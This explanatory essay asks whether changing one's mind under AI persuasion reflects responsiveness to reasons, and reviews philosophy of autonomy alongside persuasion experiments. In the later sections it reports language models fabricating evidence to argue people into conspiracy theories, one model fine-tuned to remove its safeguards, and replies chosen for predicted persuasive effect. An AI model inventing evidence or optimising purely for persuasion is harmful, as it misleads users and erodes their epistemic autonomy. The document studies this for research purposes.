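# Whether changing one's mind under superhuman AI persuasion shows responsiveness to reasons

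## What does it mean to respond to reasons, and why might a changed mind show it?

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to believe or act accordingly across a range of situations, not only the one that arises. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a belief or an action. Smoke in the hallway, for example, is a reason to believe that something is burning and a reason to leave. Philosophers developed the idea of reasons-responsiveness mainly to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do and when they govern their own lives. It now has a more practical use in designing AI assistants. AI systems change people's minds in conversation more effectively than expert human persuaders do, and a designer might want an assistant to offer counter-arguments to check whether a user's choice is really her own. Whether this check works depends on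 what a change of mind is evidence of.

Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's new restaurant. She tells an AI assistant, which argues against the plan: the lease is long, the margins are thin, and she would have nothing to live on if the restaurant closed and she then lost her job. By the end of the conversation she has dropped the plan.

She may have weighed the argument and changed her mind because she saw that losing everything would hurt her far more than missing a modest return. Or she may have paid little attention to the lease and the margins and simply trusted the assistant, as people trust an accountant. Or she may be susceptible, meaning that she tends to go along with a skilled persuader whatever the merits of the case. If so, an equally fluent argument for the restaurant would have convinced her to invest.

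Trust is harder to classify, because trusting the assistant can itself be a way of responding to reasons. If the assistant has a good record on money matters, its advice is evidence, and heeding it is sensible. But she is then responding to the assistant's record, not to anything about the restaurant. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, uses the term "blunt deference" for cases where a speaker tells someone to believe something because of some fact, without expecting the listener to appreciate why the fact supports it. Galley does not count this as persuasion, because a persuader wants the listener to appreciate why.

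The user's agreement might be a sign of autonomy because it suggests that reasons can affect her choice. If nothing the assistant said could have made a difference, not even that her friend had a fraud conviction or that the building was condemned, it would be hard to see how reasons governed her choice at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) offers two rationales for linking autonomy to reasons. One is that a person who does something badly enough does not really do it, and someone out of touch with her reasons governs herself very badly. The other is that someone who misunderstands her choice may not have authorised it. If the user wants to keep her savings safe, and invests because she mistakes a gamble for a safe investment, then in a sense she never authorised the gamble.

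Not every theory of autonomy supports the inference. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist accounts, a person governs herself when her motives fit her own point of view, however ill-informed it is. An addict with no objection to the addiction can count as autonomous, and so, presumably, can a user who ignores every argument about the restaurant but fully endorses her plan. Other philosophers say autonomy depends mainly on the ability to work out what follows from one's own beliefs and desires and adjust one's motives to match, which a person can do while being wrong about the facts. So anyone who treats openness to counter-arguments as a mark of autonomy is already favoring one kind of theory over others, though a fairly popular one.

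### The same mechanism in other cases

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of the capacity to respond to reasons. They based moral responsibility on the process that actually leads to an action, not on the options the agent had. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) illustrates this with a driver who steers right, unaware that faulty steering would have sent the car right whatever the driver tried. The driver could not have gone left, but still guides the car. Fischer calls this guidance control, and it requires that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that the mechanism be the agent's own.

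Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action came about. Ordinary deliberation and a neurosurgeon's secret stimulation of the brain are different mechanisms. We can test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by holding it fixed and varying the reasons. In the user's case, we would ask what she would have decided if she had deliberated in the same way about a tenth of her savings, or about a restaurant with twenty years of healthy accounts.

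The answer involves two separate capacities. One is receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, for which Fischer and Ravizza set a fairly high standard. Their definition, as set out in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), requires possible cases in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These cases must also form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million, and can't explain the difference. She gets the first case right, but nobody would say she understands what makes a ticket too expensive. The pattern must also be "at least minimally grounded in reality", a phrase from Fischer and Ravizza's book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's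 *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

Reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on a recognised reason. It requires only one possible scenario in which the agent sees sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, therefore describes more structure in recognition than in reaction. The argument for requiring so little is that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. Many commentators have rejected this claim, and Fischer has since argued that the rest of the theory survives without it.

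A case that the philosopher Alfred Mele put to Fischer and Ravizza shows how low their standard for responding to reasons is. Fred is so agoraphobic that he has not left his house in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, and one such case is enough to meet the standard. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result in *Replies*. They count Fred as morally responsible but say they would not blame him, and they contrast him with a person whose urge is truly irresistible or whose brain someone else is manipulating.

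Fischer's ownership condition addresses a subtler kind of manipulation. A hypnotist could in principle install a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons, but Fischer denies that the hypnotised person's decisions would be her own. On his account, a mechanism becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it. This involves seeing herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly praise or resent her for what she does through that mechanism.

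In the savings case, the user clearly passes if she deliberates in a way she would stand behind, and if she would have kept to her plan had the sum been small, dropped it sooner had the friend gone bankrupt before, and ignored the assistant had it objected to the colour of the awning. A compulsive gambler in the same position clearly fails if she agrees that the lease is ruinous and that she cannot afford the loss, but hands over the money because no consideration could stop her. She is still receptive to reasons but can no longer react to them.

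Todd and Tognazzini argue that an adequate account must also require the ability to recognise the reason actually present. They imagine Tony, who recognises everybody's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. His pattern of recognition is nearly perfect and he can act on what he recognises, so he seems to meet the account's conditions for responsibility. Yet it looks unfair to blame him for slapping you, since he could not see the one reason that counted. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that so odd a pattern is not an understandable one, but then Tony would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. This matters for persuasion because the user might have a similar blind spot. He or she might be shrewd about leases, margins and interest rates but unable to take in anything that counts against this particular friend.

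### Telling good reasons from bad

A person's responses to reasons can form an understandable pattern and still include many errors. Susan Wolf, in *Freedom within Reason* (1990), ties responsibility more closely to getting things right. *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) reports her view that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, to act "in accordance with the True and the Good". This ability to tell good reasons from bad ones and follow the good ones can be called normative competence. Someone who follows arguments attentively but cannot tell a sound one from a slick one lacks it.

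Wolf arrives at this position by rejecting two others. She argues that acting from one's own values is not enough for responsibility, because severe deprivation or conditioning may have produced those values. She also denies that responsibility requires a self that nothing outside it has shaped. She calls this stronger condition "autonomy" and thinks it is probably incoherent and in any case not worth having, because it would include the power to choose on no basis even when a good one is available. On Wolf's view, then, the user loses nothing if the argument against the restaurant is so good that, seeing its force, she cannot help but agree.

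Oddly, on Wolf's view, a person who does the right thing for the right reason can be responsible even if she could not have done otherwise, but a person who does wrong for bad reasons is responsible only if she could have done better. Fischer and Ravizza think that a fuller set of examples shows this asymmetry to be false. Wolf also allows that reason often leaves several options open, so a user who listens to the assistant and still invests, because backing her friend matters more to her than the money, may show as much competence as one who withdraws.

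### From actions to beliefs

The examples so far have been actions, but persuasion experiments mostly measure beliefs and attitudes, and people do not choose their beliefs the way they choose to turn a steering wheel. As McHugh points out in *Attitudinal Control*, nobody can believe that the sky is green in return for a reward, or put off believing something for five minutes. McHugh argues that people still have another kind of control over their beliefs, which they exercise whenever they revise one directly in the light of reasons, and so they can answer for their beliefs in a way they cannot for a headache. Intentions work the same way. For example, a person cannot intend to drink an unpleasant toxin just because someone will pay her for having the intention.

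The same conditions apply to belief with little change. A person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that is receptive and reactive to epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on whether the belief is true. Paranoid delusions fail on receptivity, because the believer explains away any evidence against them. Alienated beliefs fail on reactivity, because a person may sincerely judge that nothing supports her prejudice and still hold it. *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* contains the objection to McHugh that a belief can be responsive in this way without the believer being responsible for it. Even if so, responsiveness may still be necessary for responsibility.

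According to McHugh, someone can satisfy the condition without responding to any genuine reason on the occasion in question, because the capacity depends on a pattern across cases. Even a belief that arose from wishful thinking can qualify, provided there are cases in which she would have refused to believe what she wished. Whether she holds this particular belief for this particular reason is a separate matter, which McHugh ties to a disposition to reason. If the user now thinks the restaurant is a bad risk because of the lease, she should be disposed to argue from the lease to the risk when her friend challenges her. If she can only repeat that the assistant advised against it, the lease was probably not her reason.

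### Rational persuasion, and what a rating measures

Rational persuasion also needs a definition. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it, though they don't claim that all four are necessary. First, the persuader gets the other person to adopt an attitude. Second, the persuader does this only by giving reasons for the attitude, which excludes threats, bribes and hypnosis. Third, the other person adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons. Fourth, the persuader intends all of this. Reasons here are facts that actually count in favour of the attitude, so even a convincing falsehood is not a reason.

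The condition about the listener's recognition matters most, and Mitchell and Douglas motivate it with the example of a telephone call. You ring someone to urge her to replace her insecure old phone. She does not care about security, but while you talk she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new one. Your call changed her mind, but not through the reasons you gave. The user who weighed the argument about the lease meets the condition, but the user who merely trusted the assistant does not, at least with respect to the lease. The susceptible user is harder to classify. She may well have had the lease in mind when she gave way, but it is not obvious that this counts as recognising a reason, since a worthless consideration would have moved her just as far.

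Persuasion experiments measure changes in people's ratings rather than directly testing whether people respond to reasons. In the usual design, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, talks with the persuader, and rates it again. The difference between the two ratings is her update. Ratings can also change because of something other than the persuader's case. For instance, a second look at the question can make people less sure. Researchers therefore randomly assign other participants to a control conversation, typically on an unrelated subject, and compare the average change in the two groups.

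Suppose the user rated "Investing in the restaurant is a good idea" at 80 before the conversation and 45 after it, and that ratings in the control condition fell by 3 points on average. If participants who heard the case against investing also fell by 35 points on average, the researchers may attribute about 32 of those points to the persuasive conversation. This comparison shows that the conversation changed ratings on average, but not why any one participant's rating changed. The user could go from 80 to 45 because she weighed the lease, because she trusted the assistant, or because she would have followed any fluent speaker.

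## How much better than skilled humans do AI systems persuade, and what does the work?

In an early test, an AI was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had personal information about the person it was debating. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with another participant or with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side in three short written rounds and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their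 opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Without it, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 22%, too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and concluded that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments to the person. The human opponents were ordinary participants arguing a side they had not chosen, so the experiment did not show how an AI would do against experts.

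### Experts with money at stake

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments measured attitudes in the usual way, with ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants chatted by text with a persuader about one of ten British policy proposals, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

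The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by providing information. The human persuaders came from four groups. The table shows how much each group changed attitudes on average, compared with the control group, and how much more the AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
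| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 bonus per conversation, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and lasted three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted to choose the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI's own effect was roughly 13 points in all four comparisons.

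Because an average could hide a few people who beat the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. The highest was a debater's, at 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The AI also outperformed humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

Among people who began opposed to the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans. The AI was superhuman in the sense that it persuaded more of them than any human group did, but about half of the initial opponents it talked to still did not support the proposal.

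The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants can move an opinion slider just to be agreeable. The donations are therefore stronger evidence of the AI's lead, because giving cost participants money, though at most £1.

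These results come from text conversations between strangers, and the people being persuaded had all signed up for paid studies. Debaters and canvassers mostly persuade by speaking, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better face to face. Most of the AI's effect on attitudes had also faded when the researchers asked participants again months later.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

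Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

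Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their average effect rose by only 1 point, to 9.7 points, and the rise could easily be due to chance. This was still the best human result on attitudes, but the AI's effect was 4.1 points larger.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its lead much more. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held one version of the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The limited version made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

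So the AI won because it could write many more sentences than a champion debater, not because its sentences were more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per round, which may partly explain why it had no clear lead over humans when it lacked personal information.

When the AI had to be brief, participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the conversation fell by about half as much, which suggests that people mainly missed the arguments and information. But the researchers changed length and delay together, so a shortage of information is not the only possible explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If that is how the AI gained its lead,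 some people changed their minds partly because they had too little time to consider their own reasons.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

A larger study had already linked persuasion to the number of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models across three experiments covering 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the user.

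Larger models were moderately more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. OpenAI post-trained two versions of GPT-4o differently, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points, though they were probably the same size.

The researchers also optimised models for persuasion directly. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move the user, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to move the user most. This added 2.3 points on average for open-source models. It lifted one small model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable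 difference. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The selection procedure chooses replies for their expected effect on the user, so it favours sound arguments only if they are more persuasive.

The AI's instructions also affected how much it persuaded people. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with instructions to use particular strategies, such as telling stories. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, an increase of 27%. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length.

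Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than a point. This fits the corrected version of Salvi and colleagues' result better than the original.

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. The count includes statements like "the unemployment rate fell last year", whether true or false, but not statements like "we can do better". When the 2025 researchers compared instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for roughly half of the variation in persuasion that any of their variables could explain.

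The fit was even closer in the 2026 comparison with human experts, where claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

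These are strong correlations between group averages, but nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A model told to use evidence will choose different arguments as well as more of them. In the experiment with the slowed AI, if 1.6 extra claims per conversation were a 54% increase, as the researchers report, the coached debaters made only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better, so something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters.

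Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.01 claims per message in 1,500 conversations, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study. But the comparison probably overstates the change, because the earlier figure is an average over every version of the chatbot, including those with instructions that produced few claims.

### Whether facts do the work

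Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated what makes AI persuasive by removing possible causes one at a time. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A language model turned each answer into a statement, which the participant rated from 0 to 100, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and eight versions of this procedure.

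| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation takes the form of a debate | 11.9 |
| The rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
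| Participants rate the belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, GPT-4 still told people their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

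Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion. In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 1.4 points even among those who chatted about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs.

Most of the persuasive effect remained without the back-and-forth of conversation. In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message about politics had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

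Participants' written explanations afterwards support the same conclusion. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People can misjudge what persuaded them, but the content of the conversations is consistent with their accounts. Belief fell further when the AI's first message offered more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger drops in belief.

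Costello and colleagues also drew on an earlier experiment in the same format. In it, people changed their minds more if they scored higher on a measure of willingness to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, as one would expect if they were weighing what they read. But they completed that measure about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have affected their answers.

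Costello and colleagues conclude that many believers in conspiracy theories are more responsive to evidence than the standard picture suggests. Their experiment is good evidence against the idea that warmth or storytelling explains most of the persuasion, but weaker evidence that people weighed the facts. When the researchers removed evidence and reasoning, they also removed everything that makes a message look well supported, such as dates, figures and the names of institutions. People would have changed their minds less whether they had been examining the evidence or were merely impressed by its appearance.

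### Whether it matters who is speaking

People might also have been deferring to the AI as an impartial authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though everyone talked to GPT-4o. The label made no significant difference. Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% wrote about the expert in a way that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

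In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, although in both cases they were talking to the same model with the same instructions. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially where their health is concerned.

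*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant difference in persuasiveness between public policy messages labeled as AI-generated and those labeled as human-written, even though about nine in ten participants believed the label. A warning about bias can have more effect than a label. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that telling people the model was biased against their party reduced its corrective effect by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, but Costello and colleagues detected no such loss.

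Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so they could have missed a modest effect of disclosure. When they pooled three experiments, they found that belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, but it still fell by nearly 11 points among those whose trust was well below average. Blind deference to AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop. People who discount a biased speaker may be responding sensibly to a reason, since bias makes a speaker's selection of facts less reliable.

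### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues say their 2026 data fit three explanations of why claim density persuades. Each claim might add a little weight. More claims might make a person more likely to meet the argument that matters most to her. Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. To see which of these would count as responding to reasons, suppose the user who wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant hears 37 claims against it.

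If the claims add up in her mind, she is responding to reasons as long as she gives each one roughly the weight it deserves. The length of the lease should count for more than the colour of the awning. Three statistics about how often new restaurants close should count for little more than one, because they all support the same point. But someone who changed her view by the same amount for every claim, whatever its content and without weighing it, would also be more persuaded by more claims.

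The short-reply version of the debunking conversation gives some reason to doubt that each extra claim moves people by a fixed amount. It contained 17.7 claims on average, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, it should have been about 2.5 points less effective. Instead it was about 2.7 points more effective, with a 95% range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which excludes the predicted drop. However, the 0.3-point rate comes from British political issues and may not apply to conspiracy theories.

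Alternatively, the user might dismiss 36 of the 37 claims and be persuaded by the remaining one, that she would be personally liable for the rent if the restaurant failed. She would then clearly be responding to a reason, and she could cite it when her friend objected. On this explanation, a long list helps because it is more likely to include whatever she had overlooked. But it is also more likely to include something that persuades her for a bad reason, such as a remark that stirs up an old grudge against the friend.

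Costello and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. Their participants had explained why they held their beliefs, so the AI could address those reasons directly and may have needed fewer attempts. The small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 study is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because some models there also received the participant's own explanation of her view and gained less than a point from it. Perhaps the other models picked up much the same information during the conversation.

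The number of claims could also work as a cue. In an experiment reported in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who were apparently judging by rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood and colleagues add that argument quality should make little difference to such people, because noticing it often requires careful reading.

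If the user thinks "37 objections, so it must be a bad idea", she is not responding to the lease or the margins. She may still be responding to a different kind of reason, as she would be if she trusted an adviser with a good record. A human adviser has to work to find 37 specific objections, so that many suggests something is wrong with the plan. The same number from an AI is much weaker evidence, because the AI can write 300 words in under a second for whichever side it is told to argue. If the number alone persuaded her, 37 claims in favour of the restaurant would have persuaded her just as strongly that it was a good idea.

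## Do AI conversations move people toward false beliefs as easily as true ones?

When an AI is free to invent evidence, it moves people toward false beliefs about as far as toward true ones, at least on subjects they are unsure about. When it has to stick to accurate claims, it is much worse at promoting falsehoods but still has some success. The best evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, in which researchers can have the same model argue for or against the same claim.

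### The debunking experiment and its correction

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the evidence offered was not compelling enough and did not address each believer's own reasons. Many psychologists have instead thought that these beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. In two experiments, GPT-4 Turbo answered the evidence that believers had given for a conspiracy theory over three rounds of conversation, while other believers talked to the AI about something unrelated.

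The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on the 0 to 100 scale. The effect was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

The published data contained errors. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students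 had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The researchers' conclusion also held after the correction. They think many believers "can revise their views if presented with sufficiently compelling evidence". Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in these conversations as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

But the AI always argued for the true position, so people who respond to good evidence and people who respond to anything that looks like good evidence would both have given up some of their belief. To tell them apart, researchers also needed to have the AI argue for the conspiracy theories.

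### The same AI arguing the other way

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments in which AI argued people into or out of conspiracy theories. They call arguing someone into a conspiracy theory "bunking". The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and included 2,724 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against it, and rated their belief in it. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

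Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways. Debunking believers and bunking sceptics would have compared two kinds of people as well as two kinds of argument. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so bunking almost always meant moving someone away from the truth.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had further trained to remove its safeguards, and they allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief started at about 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the claim and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The difference between the sizes of these changes could easily be due to chance.

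The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place and the same permission to make things up. The safeguards made no visible difference. When told to promote the theory, the model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, as the altered version had. Belief rose by 11.9 points after bunking and fell by 12.9 points after debunking.

One participant in this experiment initially saw a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied fabricated evidence. The participant first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, ended by calling for people to stand up to those in power, and then put the chance at 99%.

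These experiments had no control group that talked about something unrelated, so they cannot show how far ratings would have drifted without persuasion. A general drift would not change the gap of about 25 points between people the AI argued into a theory and people it argued out of one, but it could change which direction looks easier. For example, if ratings tend to fall a little when people rate a theory a second time, bunking was slightly more powerful than it appears and debunking slightly less.

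In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments of the bunking AI, which made the false case, as stronger than those of the debunking AI, with average ratings of 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5. They also said that the bunking AI told them more they had not heard before, and they found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking.

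Costello and colleagues point out that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the bunking AI affirmed their judgement while the debunking AI challenged it. That could explain some of the difference in the ratings. Even so, the ratings give reason to doubt that people will notice when an argument is bad.

Debunking had the advantage in producing large shifts, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. Bunking more often produced small shifts. It may have persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while debunking persuaded fewer people but led more of them to abandon the theory. One explanation is that decisive evidence is easier to find against a false theory than for it.

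Part of the difference may arise, though, because the average participant started above the midpoint and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. Costello and colleagues also made this comparison only after seeing the data, although they found the same pattern in a later experiment.

### What happened when the AI had to be accurate

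For the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers went back to ordinary GPT-4o. They no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker then scored the model's claims in all three experiments from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking | Rise in belief from bunking (points) | Fall in belief from debunking (points) |
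|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction made false claims rare, even when the model was bunking. It also cut the effect of bunking by roughly two thirds, while debunking stayed about as effective as before.

The average of 4.6 points combines two different kinds of conversation, so it does not by itself show that people see through a false theory once the AI stops lying about it. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. When the researchers read 60 of these, they found that the model had often begun by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in the conversations where the model did not comply. That lowers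 the average for bunking, but the people in those conversations were responding to a debunking.

In the other 85% of conversations, the model argued for the theory using mostly accurate claims and kept 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had when it was free to make things up, which works out to a rise of nearly 8 points. So bunking lost about 7 points, about 4 from weaker persuasion and about 3 because the model refused or switched sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to non-compliance, but on their figures it accounts for no more than about half.

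Only the weaker persuasion could reveal anything about how people respond to evidence. It is hard to measure because the model did not refuse at random. It may have refused to promote the least plausible theories, which would make persuasion easier in the remaining bunking conversations. The researchers therefore compared bunking with debunking only for theories that the model would have agreed to promote. Bunking was still weaker by 3.1 points, but the uncertainty range ran from almost zero to about 6 points.

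The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they label all of its results exploratory. The comparison with the model that was free to make things up is also between two groups recruited at different times, with average ages of 59 and 48. This difference probably matters less than the lack of preregistration, because debunking worked about equally well in both groups, so the later group was not simply harder to persuade.

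The obvious explanation for why accurate bunking persuades less is that true facts don't support a false theory as well as invented ones can. An AI allowed to invent evidence can describe a leaked memo in which officials confess, while one limited to the truth has to rely on odd coincidences. If people were less impressed by the coincidences, they were weighing what they heard. But an AI told to be accurate might also hedge more and sound less sure, and people may have been responding to its tone. The number of claims probably doesn't explain the difference, because the accurate AI made about 12 concrete, checkable claims per conversation, nearly as many as the AI that was allowed to invent them.

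### Misleading people with true claims

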